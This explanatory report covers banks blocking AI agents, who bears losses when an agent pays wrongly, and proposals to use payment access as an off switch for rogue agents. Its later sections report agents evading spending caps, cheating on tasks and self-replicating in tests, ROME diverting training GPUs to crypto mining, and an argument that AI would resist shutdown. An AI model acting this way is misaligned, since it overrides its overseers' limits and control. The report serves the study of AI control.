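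Merchants told the *Journal* that they pay higher fees to accept the virtual card because it counts as a commercial card. On a $45 kettle, each extra percentage point in fees would cost the shop another 45 cents.

JPMorgan is open to letting agents hold its cards on terms it has agreed to. On December 7, The Information reported that the bank was talking to leading technology firms about letting their agents pay with Chase cards, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026). The bank's block on card numbers gives those firms a reason to reach a deal.

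### What the banks saw

Axios reported on October 22, citing unnamed sources, that major banks had detected outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a login, but the bank had not authorised it.

In some stranger cases, agents had telephoned call centres or appeared to do things their users had not asked for. Even these agents were not necessarily rogue, and nor was the one that bought eggs for a journalist without asking. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, applied the term "rogue agents" to far more agents than the evidence supports when he warned investors that there might be thousands.

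The evidence is also thin. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately verify the detections. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although it had begun to block agents.

The banks' claim that they struggle to tell authorised agents from rogue ones is more plausible. A bank recognises a customer by her password, her device and perhaps a code sent to her phone. An agent running in her browser has the password and the device, and she will willingly give it the code. One executive told Axios that his bank struggled to tell whether a user had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue and broken into the account.

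The best argument for blocking every agent a bank can detect is that criminals use agents too, and a bank that cannot distinguish a thief's agent from a customer's has to admit both or block both. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Blocking still fails against any agent that imitates a person well enough, and thieves have more reason than customers to make their agents do so.

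### Fraud or deposits?

The banks have a second reason to keep agents out, which they mention less in public. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, equal to 16% of their liabilities. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

These figures come from a *Financial Times* report. Albu relays them next to a warning from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, and leaves it unclear whether the newspaper or Apollo did the calculation. Slok argued that AI assistants could automatically move households' idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average American checking account pays 0.1%, so $5,000 earns $5 a year there, compared with $165 to $250 in the higher-paying accounts. If every household did this, he warned, banks would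 lose much of the cheap money they lend out. Apollo has an interest here because it competes with banks for savings and as a lender.

The $47 billion is an upper bound because it assumes that every dollar starts to earn 3%. Companies keep much of this money on hand for wages and suppliers, and households need some of it for bills. If a quarter of the money had to earn 3%, the cost would be about $12 billion. Charles Scharf, Wells Fargo's chief executive, called the fear exaggerated because better-paying accounts have long existed and customers can already switch easily online. But many people never get round to switching, and an agent would do it for them.

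Banks told regulators that agents might move idle deposits, but that worry cannot explain everything they did. JPMorgan also blocked agents from making credit card purchases, which take nothing out of a JPMorgan deposit account at the time of purchase. Bank of America and Citi kept agents out of deposit accounts while agents continued to use the banks' credit cards. This would fit a fear of losing deposits, but it would fit a fear of fraud equally well, because a cardholder can dispute a purchase and a bank transfer is much harder to reverse.

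Blocking logins also protects deposits only partly. Once a customer has linked her checking account to a savings app, the app can pull money out through the ordinary US transfer system without any agent logging in to the bank.

Both motives support the proposal by Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, that a person should approve a transfer before the money leaves. Once agents could prove who they were and what their users had agreed to, the motives would lead to different rules, because a bank worried only about fraud would let an agent move savings to a competitor.

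### Who bears the loss

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits customers' losses from theft. A customer who loses her bank card and reports it within two business days usually bears at most $50. As Colliander explains, the protection does not cover transfers by someone she gave access to until she tells the bank that this person no longer has her permission. If she gives her nephew her password so that he can take $200 and he takes $2,000, she bears the loss.

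No American court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court treated the agent as a tool under the anti-hacking law. If courts took the same view of a bank transfer, they would probably treat it as the customer's own, and she would lose. She would also lose if they looked instead to the company behind the agent, because she had given that company access.

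The table applies these rules to some invented cases. Where a case involves an agent, the answer is a prediction.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief steals her password and sends himself $2,000, and she reports it promptly | The bank, apart from her small share |
| An agent she let in sends $2,000 to the wrong person | The customer |
| She tells the agent to stop but does not tell the bank, and it pays again | The customer |
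| She tells the bank that the agent has lost her permission, and it pays again | The bank |
| A hacker steals her login from the AI company and empties the account | The bank, although Citi's terms place the harm on her |

Citi's clause may not survive a challenge in the last case, because the customer did not give the hacker access. Regulation E does not let a bank make a customer bear more of a loss because she was careless, and a contract cannot take away the rights the regulation gives her. Colliander notes that the terms at Wells Fargo and JPMorgan apply only as far as the law allows.

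Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, also offers little help to someone who handed over her card and regrets the purchase, though it does let her dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, whoever ordered them. American Banker's December 2025 opinion piece *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* argues that both rules may leave customers unprotected when an authorised agent makes a mistake, and that this may damage banks' reputations.

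Wells Fargo's November terms build on an older rule about people who act for a customer. The previous version, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), already made customers responsible for anything their representatives did, including transactions "you did not want or intend". But Wells Fargo gives each representative a separate username, which it can disable. When an agent uses the customer's own login, the bank has no separate username to disable.

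The bank therefore made the customer responsible for withdrawing the agent's permission in time, keeping proof of the withdrawal, and showing it on request. American Banker, which first reported this, found no other bank that tied liability to such proof. A spokesperson said that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot always see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she told the agent to stop but it carries on. Even though such an agent would be rogue, the terms would hold her responsible until she told the bank.

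A customer who contests a loss may never reach a judge. Wells Fargo's agreement from May sent most disputes to private arbitration and barred class actions, and the bank's list of key changes for November does not alter those terms. Recovering the loss from the AI company is also difficult, because such companies' terms usually cap their liability to users at a small sum. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told a House committee in September that AI labs should not be shielded from liability, because making developers answer for their products was the best way to ensure safety.

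Backbase's *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026), which draws on an interview with Kelvin Chen, head of policy at the Consumer Bankers Association, concluded that the question has no clear answer and that the bank is left with the unresolved liability. This helps explain why banks hurried to settle the question in their contracts.

An opinion piece in the trade magazine Digital Transactions (2026) cites Zelle, a payment service owned by large banks, as a precedent. Regulation E did not protect people who were persuaded by scammers to send money themselves. After years of pressure from victims, consumer groups and Congress, the banks on Zelle began refunding some of these victims in 2023. Britain went further in 2024 and required banks to refund most of them.

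### What regulators have said

Albu reports that American regulators privately welcomed the blocks and that bank executives had taken their concerns about customers' use of agents to the Federal Reserve. Officials thought the law might have to settle how customers authorise autonomous systems to act for them and who is liable when those systems go wrong. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the chip-tracking bill, had raised the question of liability in June, according to a page on his website, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (Bank Policy Institute, 2026).

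PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that by December, regulators were also examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable for what agents do. Regulators can welcome banks' blocks on agents and still question these contracts, because a bank that lets an agent in and disclaims liability moves any loss to the customer instead of preventing it, as a block would.

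### The open-banking rule and the objections

American customers have no clear right to use an AI agent to access their bank accounts. The closest thing is an open-banking rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued in October 2024, which would have required banks to share customers' data for free with companies the customers chose. Banking groups sued immediately, and in 2025 the bureau decided to rewrite the rule. That September, Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan for access to the bank's customer data.

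The Trump administration was reviewing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new open-banking proposal in August 2026, according to *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026). *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expected either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on what the proposal allowed banks to charge.

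The 2010 law behind the rule counts "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual" as a consumer. Congress presumably had people and companies in mind. In 2025 the CFPB asked the public who should qualify as a representative, and the agency's answer could decide whether an AI company may collect a customer's data. Even a generous rule would mainly protect read-only access, because it would cover data and would not require banks to make transfers for an agent.

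Customers have stronger rights in the European Union than in the United States. A company with the right licence can start a payment from a customer's bank account with her consent, and the bank may not refuse just because the company is an outsider. The customer usually has to approve the payment herself. If the payment was unauthorised, her bank refunds her, then recovers the money from the company if the company was at fault.

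Technology firms object that the customer should decide who may see and use her account. Financial technology companies went to court to defend the 2024 rule on that ground, and Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, also supported the rule. The National Consumer Law Center has long argued that banks should bear more of the losses from payments that customers did not really intend, which is contrary to the new terms. The two objections conflict, because a bank that had to cover agents' mistakes would have a stronger reason to keep agents out.

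Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still help with money if more banks blocked it. It pointed to Poppy, a standard it is developing with the customer service company Sierra that would let an agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. This would solve the problem banks describe, which is that they don't know whose agent they are dealing with. It would also make the agent easy to refuse, which is why Perplexity chose not to label its assistant on Amazon.

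## The proposal to use payment access as an off switch for AI agents

In September 2025, Peter Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments division, suggested that banks and payment companies could refuse to handle an AI agent's money if the agent escaped human control. He was writing on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff give their own views rather than its policy. The American banks that began shutting out agents in October 2026 used the same power for a different purpose, to protect their customers, their deposits or both.

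Most proposals for controlling AI restrict the chips needed to train a model. Denton is more concerned with what happens after training, when companies connect the model to new tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls such improvements "unhobbling", because they make a model much more capable with little extra computing power. Money may matter more than either tool, since an agent with money could hire people to do what it can't, rent computers to run copies of itself, or buy advertising to sway opinion.

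An agent running on several cloud services in several countries can't be stopped by switching off one machine, and it may resist being shut down. But it has to pay for things, and Denton argues that withdrawing its access to Visa, SWIFT or Stripe could work as a "de facto 'kill switch'". A few companies handle most payments (financial activity is concentrated), and they can see each payment (detectable), refuse it (excludable) and measure its amount (quantifiable).

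Access is also easy to restore. Under what Denton calls "reversible unhobbling", regulators could let agents use money, take the access away if something went wrong, and relax the rules if the fears proved exaggerated. Rules against money laundering already work on similar lines. They don't catch every criminal, and Denton asks only that controls on agents cause enough friction to hold back the behaviour regulators want to stop.

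### The five measures

Denton lists five possible rules in one sentence and doesn't specify the details. To illustrate how they might fit together, suppose a café owner has an agent that spends about $2,000 a month on coffee, milk and cups.

1. **Registered wallets.** The owner registers the agent's wallet in her name and declares that a program controls it.
2. **Managed interfaces.** The agent reaches the bank through a separate connection for programs. The bank can narrow or close this connection without affecting the owner's own login.
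3. **Caps and purpose limits.** The wallet can spend up to $2,500 a month, and only with catering suppliers.
4. **Alerts.** When the agent tries to send $1,900 to a supplier it has never used, the bank holds the payment and asks the owner.
5. **Prepared powers to deny service.** If a dangerous agent is spreading, an authority that already has the legal power orders banks to refuse its payments, or those of every agent of the same kind.

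The owner's own card would keep working. Denton calls this a two-tiered financial system, in which people keep their present freedom and agents get a restricted version of it.

Companies have already built parts of this. Mastercard registers agents, and its tokens have spending limits. Gong proposes a rule for alerts that would suit the café. An agent may pay small sums for things its owner has approved in advance, but a new counterparty, an unusual amount or a change in the wallet's permissions triggers an alert to a person.

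The fifth measure would change the most, because it would turn a company's discretion into a public power. Canada had to improvise such a power in 2022, and its police told banks to look for protesters in the news. An authority could instead decide in advance whom to block and on what evidence. Denton suggests that a central bank might hold the emergency powers where financial stability is at risk, while consumer regulators keep the register and industry bodies set the standards for interfaces. A new authority could also do all of this. The proposal does not discuss how the owner of a wrongly blocked agent would appeal.

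### Identifying the agent and its owner

Registration helps only if a bank can match a payment to a registered agent. On this point, Denton refers to work by Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and his co-authors.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed attaching an identifier to some of the actions of AI agents, including the purchases they make for users. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea by proposing an ID for each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session, and two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if a hacker has hijacked one. The ID would contain a unique string and could link to the system's safety documentation, its past incidents and the IDs of any other agents it had created.

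A malfunctioning shopping agent might flood several websites with faulty requests. Each site can block it, but the agent can move to the next one. If every site saw the same ID, they could all report it to the company running the agent, which could shut down that one session and tell the user. Links between IDs would also help the police trace a scam that one agent had divided among many others.

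In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) add two ideas that bear directly on payments, identity binding and agent channels. Identity binding ties an agent to a person or company, as a number plate ties a car to its owner. An intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only when the law required, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. An agent channel gives agents their own entrance to a service. If a malicious message were spreading from agent to agent, a payment company could close that entrance without cutting off people.

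Agents need a reason to use a channel built for them, such as faster service or higher limits. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the chance to establish such channels might not last, because agents would soon be able to use websites made for people well. By the autumn of 2026 agents were logging in to shops and banks with their users' passwords, so a separate channel had less to offer them. The banks' blocks may now make it more attractive, if they can keep agents off the ordinary websites.

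Chan and colleagues acknowledge several limits of IDs in their 2024 paper. A person who runs an agent on their own computer has no company to issue the ID. People could lend their IDs or use them to buy things for others, much as adults buy alcohol for teenagers. An attacker could copy an ID and leave its owner to take the blame, and a government could force companies to reveal who was using which agent. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited experiments, especially with large financial transactions. They want services to keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps at a slower rate, a milder policy than Denton's mandatory registration.

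Certificates for well-behaved agents could also mislead. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did so without checking them, and a 2009 study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them all. An investigator places a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that runs the agent's model then searches its records for the text and finds the account. This worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody was trying to hide the agent. When users are trying to hide, the method relies on the canary's meaning rather than its exact words, so that filtering it out also spoils the agent's work. But the method needs a company with records to search, so it would probably not find the owner of an agent that runs on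 an open-weight model on a private machine.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

An agent would need servers to run copies of itself, and the company renting out the servers might not know who its customer was. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. BIS, the department's export control agency, presented the plan as a defence against foreign hackers who rent American servers.

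National Law Review describes three parts. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to run a customer identification programme, much as banks do under know-your-customer rules. The department could restrict access by certain foreigners or from certain countries. Companies would also have to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, replied that identity checks are costly, hard on small companies and ineffective against abuse at scale. The last objection is the most serious for rogue agents, because an agent with a stolen identity might pass the check. But the agent would first have to obtain that identity, and the cloud company would have a record for investigators to follow.

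The proposal came from presidents of both parties. President Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021, and President Biden added the reports on AI training in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That March, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* continues to argue for identity checks, saying that their absence let Chinese companies use restricted computing power undetected.

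US policy has since focused on the customer's country. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In November, before the bill had become law, BIS issued its rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule counts the combined computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work among them.

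To comply, a data centre has to learn where its large customers' parent companies are based, but not whether a person or a program is behind an account. An agent renting ten of Nvidia's H100 chips in an American's name would be far below the rule's threshold and attract no attention.

### How well the properties hold up

The claim that agents' payments are concentrated in a few companies has the best support. Denton predicted that even decentralised financial networks would develop chokepoints over time, and agents already make nearly all their blockchain payments in Circle's stablecoin. But Circle, Coinbase, Visa and Mastercard are all American, so the US government can give orders to the companies themselves, while a British regulator could give orders only to their British operations. If other countries came to depend on the off switch, the US government would control much of it.

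Detection is the weakest point. Banks say they struggle to tell a customer's agent from a thief's, or even from the customer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as still less mature than other infrastructure for agents. Refusals also make detection harder by giving makers a reason to hide their agents. A register that existed mainly to make agents easy to refuse would give makers the same motive that Perplexity had for leaving its shopping assistant unlabelled. Registration would need to offer some benefit, such as lower fees or protection against fraud.

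Companies can exclude an account, often within minutes, but an agent can use more than one. If a shopper's agent loses its payment token, she can type in her card number or do the buying herself. WikiLeaks' supporters got around the card networks by donating through a foundation. A rogue agent may have no supporters and would then have to deceive people or steal, so exclusion could work better against it than against the assistants that banks are blocking now.

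Refusing an agent's payment blocks the purchase but doesn't stop the program. An agent whose servers are paid for until the end of the month can keep running until then, and one running on hijacked computers has no server bill to pay.

Payments are easy to count, but a cap on a wallet limits an agent only if the agent has one wallet. At the reported price of Anthropic's lease from SpaceX, a graphics processor costs about $3,850 a month. An agent with one wallet capped at $100 a month could not rent a processor for even a day, but an agent with 39 such wallets could rent one for the whole month. Regulators would have to apply the cap to the owner, and it would work only if the register of owners were accurate.

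It is also uncertain whether agents respect spending caps. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that most of the frontier models in a Cornell Tech and Yale study exceeded users' caps. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), however, found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, each failed only one of 80 payment tasks and made no payment or budget errors.

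GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks designed to trick the agent, while GPT-6 Luna, from the same company, passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. Repeat charges and prices above the list price accounted for 112 of the 141 scams the benchmark recorded. A monthly cap would miss many of these, because paying a $5 bill twice stays well within a $100 limit. A program that compares each charge with earlier receipts and listed prices could catch them.

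*Agent Money Benchmark* recommends setting each model's spending limit according to its measured performance. That seems sensible for ordinary purchases. A limit used as an off switch has to hold even if the model tries to get around it, so the bank or card network should enforce it on its own computers, where the agent cannot change it.

Operators can easily restore access when they want to. Canadian banks unfroze the protesters' accounts within about ten days, while DataCell needed more than two years and a supreme court ruling to get WikiLeaks' card payments back. Mistakenly blocking an agent would usually do less harm than either of these cutoffs, because people could still do the buying themselves. A café owner, for example, could order her own milk. That safeguard will weaken as businesses hand more of their buying to agents and keep fewer people who know how to do it.

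### Agents that hold cryptocurrency

Denton concedes that an agent could keep its money in crypto, beyond the reach of banks, but argues that most economic activity that matters, such as buying supplies and hiring people, still runs through the regulated financial system. To use that system, an agent would have to go through an on-ramp or off-ramp, where a company can check the agent.

Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, are less confident. They describe an agent whose user tells it to increase its crypto holdings. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that takes in and pays out money automatically. The contract's address carries no name, so investigators may not be able to find the agent. Nobody can edit or delete the contract, so it can keep collecting money from victims after the agent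 is shut down.

Any off switch has a serious problem if the harm no longer depends on the agent. There is a precedent for a program outlasting an attempt to stop it, as Tornado Cash kept running after the US Treasury sanctioned it.

Marino and Juels also worry that AI agents could use smart contracts to pay strangers to help with crimes. A criminal usually has to find accomplices who trust him to pay. A smart contract can hold the reward and release it once the work is done, so an agent could recruit people who don't trust it, and some might not know they were working for a program.

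The paper also challenges Denton's reliance on ramps. Some exchanges barely check their customers, and as more businesses accept stablecoins, fewer payments have to be changed into ordinary money. An agent that earned its tokens on a blockchain would not need an on-ramp. If it then paid a server company in stablecoins, the off-ramp would check only the server company, perhaps weeks after the agent had received its servers.

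Marino and Juels overstate their case when they say that nobody can freeze blockchain accounts. This is true of bitcoin and ether, but issuers can freeze stablecoins, as they acknowledge elsewhere, and agents mostly spend stablecoins. They also raise several objections to their own argument. Anyone can read most blockchains, which makes addresses less anonymous than they seem. Some contracts include a way for somebody to stop them, and Ethereum has been rolled back at least once. Better training might also make agents safe enough that the danger never becomes large.

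Their remedies resemble Denton's. They want developers to test agents before giving them crypto, set spending limits, and require several signatures for some transactions. They also suggest that stablecoin issuers could demand evidence of human approval when a payment looks abnormal, much like Denton's alerts but with Circle or Tether in place of the bank. But the issuer checks work only on tokens that have an issuer, and the other measures work only if developers cooperate.

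How much this objection matters depends on how much money a dangerous agent needs. Sanctions cut the money flowing into Tornado Cash by about two-thirds within a month, a success by Denton's standard of adequate friction. The same cut would be a poor result against an agent that needed only a few thousand dollars for servers, because the remaining third was far more than that.

### Would property rights be safer than an off switch?

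Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, make an opposite proposal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that the law should let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They argue this on grounds of human safety and set aside the question of whether AI systems can suffer.

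Future AI systems might match people at most economically valuable work and have goals people do not share. Under present law, such a system would belong to the company that made it. The company would have good reason to shut it down or retrain it, because a system that shares 80% of the company's goals is worth more than one that shares 40%. The system would have good reason to resist, because it could not pursue its goals afterwards. The two would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to strike first if it expects the other to act, even though both would be better off at peace.

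Salib and Goldstein use ordinary trade, which has the same structure, to show what contracts do. In each pair in the table, the buyer's payoff comes first and the seller's second.

| What happens | Without a contract | With an enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Buyer doesn't pay, seller delivers | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller doesn't deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
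| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a contract, the buyer does better by not paying, getting 5 instead of 3 if the seller delivers and 1 instead of 0 if the seller doesn't. The same is true of the seller, so they don't trade and each gets 1. With a contract, a court makes whoever breaks it pay damages. The buyer now does better by paying, getting 3 instead of 2 if the seller delivers and 2 instead of 1 if the seller doesn't. The same is true of the seller, so both perform and each gets 3.

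People and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. They could instead make many small deals, such as trading a new vaccine for computing power. Each deal would benefit both sides, and the prospect of more deals would give both a reason to keep the peace.

War also destroys resources. If it would destroy 20% of everything and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% of the present total from fighting. Any peaceful division that gave both sides more than 40% would be better for both.

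The argument implies that threats are a weak form of control. A system that already expects its owner to shut it down has little more to lose, so threatening to cut off its money would hardly deter it. Denton could answer that his switch is meant to make the agent unable to buy things, whatever the agent expects, so it does not depend on deterrence.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make matters worse. An AI system with property could buy computing power, weapons or influence until it was strong enough to defeat humanity easily and had nothing to gain from trade. They consider this less likely than an attack by a system without rights, because in their model such a system is almost certain to attack if it is strong enough to threaten people but not strong enough to win easily. On this view, rights would at worst delay a conflict that was coming anyway.

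Much of Salib and Goldstein's argument for giving AI systems property rights depends on the assumption that monitoring and shutdown could not keep a strong system in check for years. If they could, giving the system property would only add to the resources of something people already controlled. Salib and Goldstein would class it as a weaker system, for which rights make little difference either way. But developers would have to know which kind of system they had before giving it a bank account, and a system with something to gain might hide its strength. Their game-theoretic model also has another stable outcome, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to, so rights help only if both sides believe the rights will last.

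Both proposals put conditions on an AI system's use of money. Denton would let agents spend money under limits, and Salib and Goldstein would let the law withdraw an AI system's rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous to people. Freezing the system's account would be an obvious way to enforce that condition. The proposals differ over how secure an agent's money is when it has not broken the conditions. If an official could freeze an agent's account on suspicion, without a hearing, the agent could not count on being paid and would have less reason to keep its side of a bargain.

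An AI system that looked at how people have treated one another would have reason to doubt that legal rights would protect its access to money. WikiLeaks, the Canadian protesters and the judges in The Hague all had legal rights, but none of them could use those rights to avoid losing access to their money.

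## Tests and incidents in which AI agents sought money or computing power

Denton's off switch would work on an agent that has to buy what it needs. AI models are getting better at buying computing power in tests, but the misbehaving agents that developers have reported so far ran on computers that someone else was already paying for.

### RepliBench

To copy itself to a new machine, a model needs its weights (the file of numbers that makes it work) and chips that can run them. In April 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests of how well models can do this without help. The tests cover four stages: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy running. The tasks include buying servers from a cloud company and passing the know-your-customer checks that control access to financial services.

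In AISI's first results, models could rent cloud servers but struggled with the identity checks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The five best models that summer did well at obtaining money and computing power but less well at copying themselves onto a machine and keeping control of it. Refusing payment would therefore obstruct the models at the stage they handle best.

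Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has a 60% chance of getting through each of the four stages. Its chance of completing all four is then 0.6⁴ ≈ 13%. If banks and cloud companies halved its chance of getting computing power, this would fall to 0.3 × 0.6³ ≈ 6.5%. But an agent that could make ten independent attempts would still have a 1 − (1 − 0.065)¹⁰ ≈ 49% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 75%. Such barriers work best if each failed attempt alerts somebody, so that the agent gets only one or two attempts.

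AISI ran simplified versions of these tasks in controlled environments. It cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try. At the time, AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted.

Those scores are more than a year old. The blog Demystify (2026) reports that in tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, AI agents' success rate at self-replication rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Palisade had weakened the defences in its test environment, which suggests that the agents were breaking into machines rather than renting them. If so, there was no payment for a bank or card network to refuse.

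### What a self-sustaining population would need

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, described in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) how AI agents outside anyone's control might multiply. They would earn money, spend it on chips, run more copies of themselves and hide from the authorities. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR concluded that there is no decisive barrier to this, and that such a population could grow until it matched the work of millions of people.

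METR's example of how an agent could get money is business email compromise, a scam in which criminals pose as a supplier or an executive and persuade a company to pay them. Banks have a real chance to intervene because the victim pays into an account that somebody had to open, and a bank can sometimes recover the money if the victim complains within a few days. An agent may be easier to stop when it steals money than when it spends it, because a payment to a cloud company looks much more ordinary than a company's sudden transfer to a stranger.

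METR also thought that agents could obtain chips without legal standing. Although crime is hard to prevent, renting thousands of chips might be easier to block, since few companies offer that many. Smuggling to China weakens this argument, because smugglers got large numbers of chips past American export controls. But they had front companies, warehouses and staff to plug the machines in, while agents would have to hire or deceive people to do the physical work.

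### What it costs to run an agent

An agent that rents eight chips, the number in a standard AI server, at $2.50 an hour each would pay 8 × $2.50 × 24 = $480 a day.

The $2.50 rate is an assumption. Anthropic's reported lease from SpaceX works out to roughly $5.27 an hour per processor. An agent could not sign a lease of that size and would face a different price, but the two figures give a plausible range.

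Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The table applies that rate to both prices.

| Price per chip per hour | Eight chips, per day | Per 30 days | Same ability a year later, per day | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (assumed) | $480 | $14,400 | $37 | $1,110 |
| $5.27 (reported lease) | $1,010 | $30,300 | $78 | $2,330 |

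The last two columns probably understate the agent's running costs. Epoch AI measured the cost of answering test questions, and much of the fall in that cost comes from smaller, more efficient models rather than cheaper chips. At $2.50 an hour, $37 buys less than 15 hours on one chip. An agent could run on so little only by switching to a newer, smaller model, which an agent that wanted to preserve itself might not regard as itself. If it kept its own weights, its costs would fall only with cheaper chips and better software for running the old model.

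Even so, amounts of this size are hard to spot. American banks generally have to report suspicious transactions once they total $5,000. An agent spending $480 a day would reach that total in 11 days, and one spending $37 a day would reach it in about four and a half months. In either case, the bank would first have to find the payments suspicious.

Denton's monthly cap would have the same problem. With its $2,500 limit, the café owner's agent could not keep spending $480 a day on renting AI chips but could easily spend $37 a day. A rule that the agent may pay only catering suppliers would stop both, because a café has no reason to rent them. Limits on whom an agent may pay will therefore stay effective longer than limits on how much it may spend.

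As computing gets cheaper, stolen money also buys more of it. The FBI received about 21,000 complaints of business email compromise in 2024, with losses of about $2.8 billion, or roughly $130,000 per complaint. That amount would rent eight chips for about nine months at $480 a day, or for more than nine years at $37 a day.

The agents' ability to multiply depends on each copy earning more than it costs to run. A copy that earned $50 a day from honest work would run out of money if it cost $480 a day to run, and make a small profit if it cost $37. But its competitors' costs would fall too, and legitimate companies with far more chips would push down the price of the work. Fraud faces less of that competition, so agents short of money would have a reason to turn to it.

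### Agents inside AI companies

An agent that works for an AI company already has access to chips without paying for them. In early 2026, METR studied whether such agents might start a "rogue deployment", meaning that they would run inside the company without its permission. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model for the study.

According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but they lacked the means to make it withstand an active effort to shut it down.

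An agent that is stuck on a task may take more computing power simply because that would help, not because it wishes to survive. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, developers train models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

### ROME and the mining software

A team at Alibaba built ROME, a model for programming and other multi-step tasks. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. ROME ran its code in isolated environments.

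According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, some of which looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When they compared the alert times with the training records, they found that the agent itself had diverted graphics processors from training to mining and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. None of its tasks had called for either action.

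The public account relies on the researchers' own report, and they did not publish how much computing power the agent took, how long the mining lasted or who would have received the coins. They describe the behaviour as a side effect of letting a model use tools freely during reinforcement learning. In response, they trained ROME on tasks with hidden security traps and on examples of an agent avoiding them. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected in *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) that nobody knows why the agent mined, and that the law did not require the developers to report the incident or admit outside investigators.

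Refusing payments would not have stopped the AI agent ROME from mining cryptocurrency. A blockchain that rewards mining pays whoever does the computation, without an account or an identity check, and Alibaba was paying for the electricity and the chips. An exchange could have refused to change the coins into ordinary money, but by then the agent would already have used the processors. Alibaba owned the machines, so it could cut off the computing as soon as it knew about the mining. It learned of the mining from a network monitor, after the usual measures of training progress had shown no sign of it.

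### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

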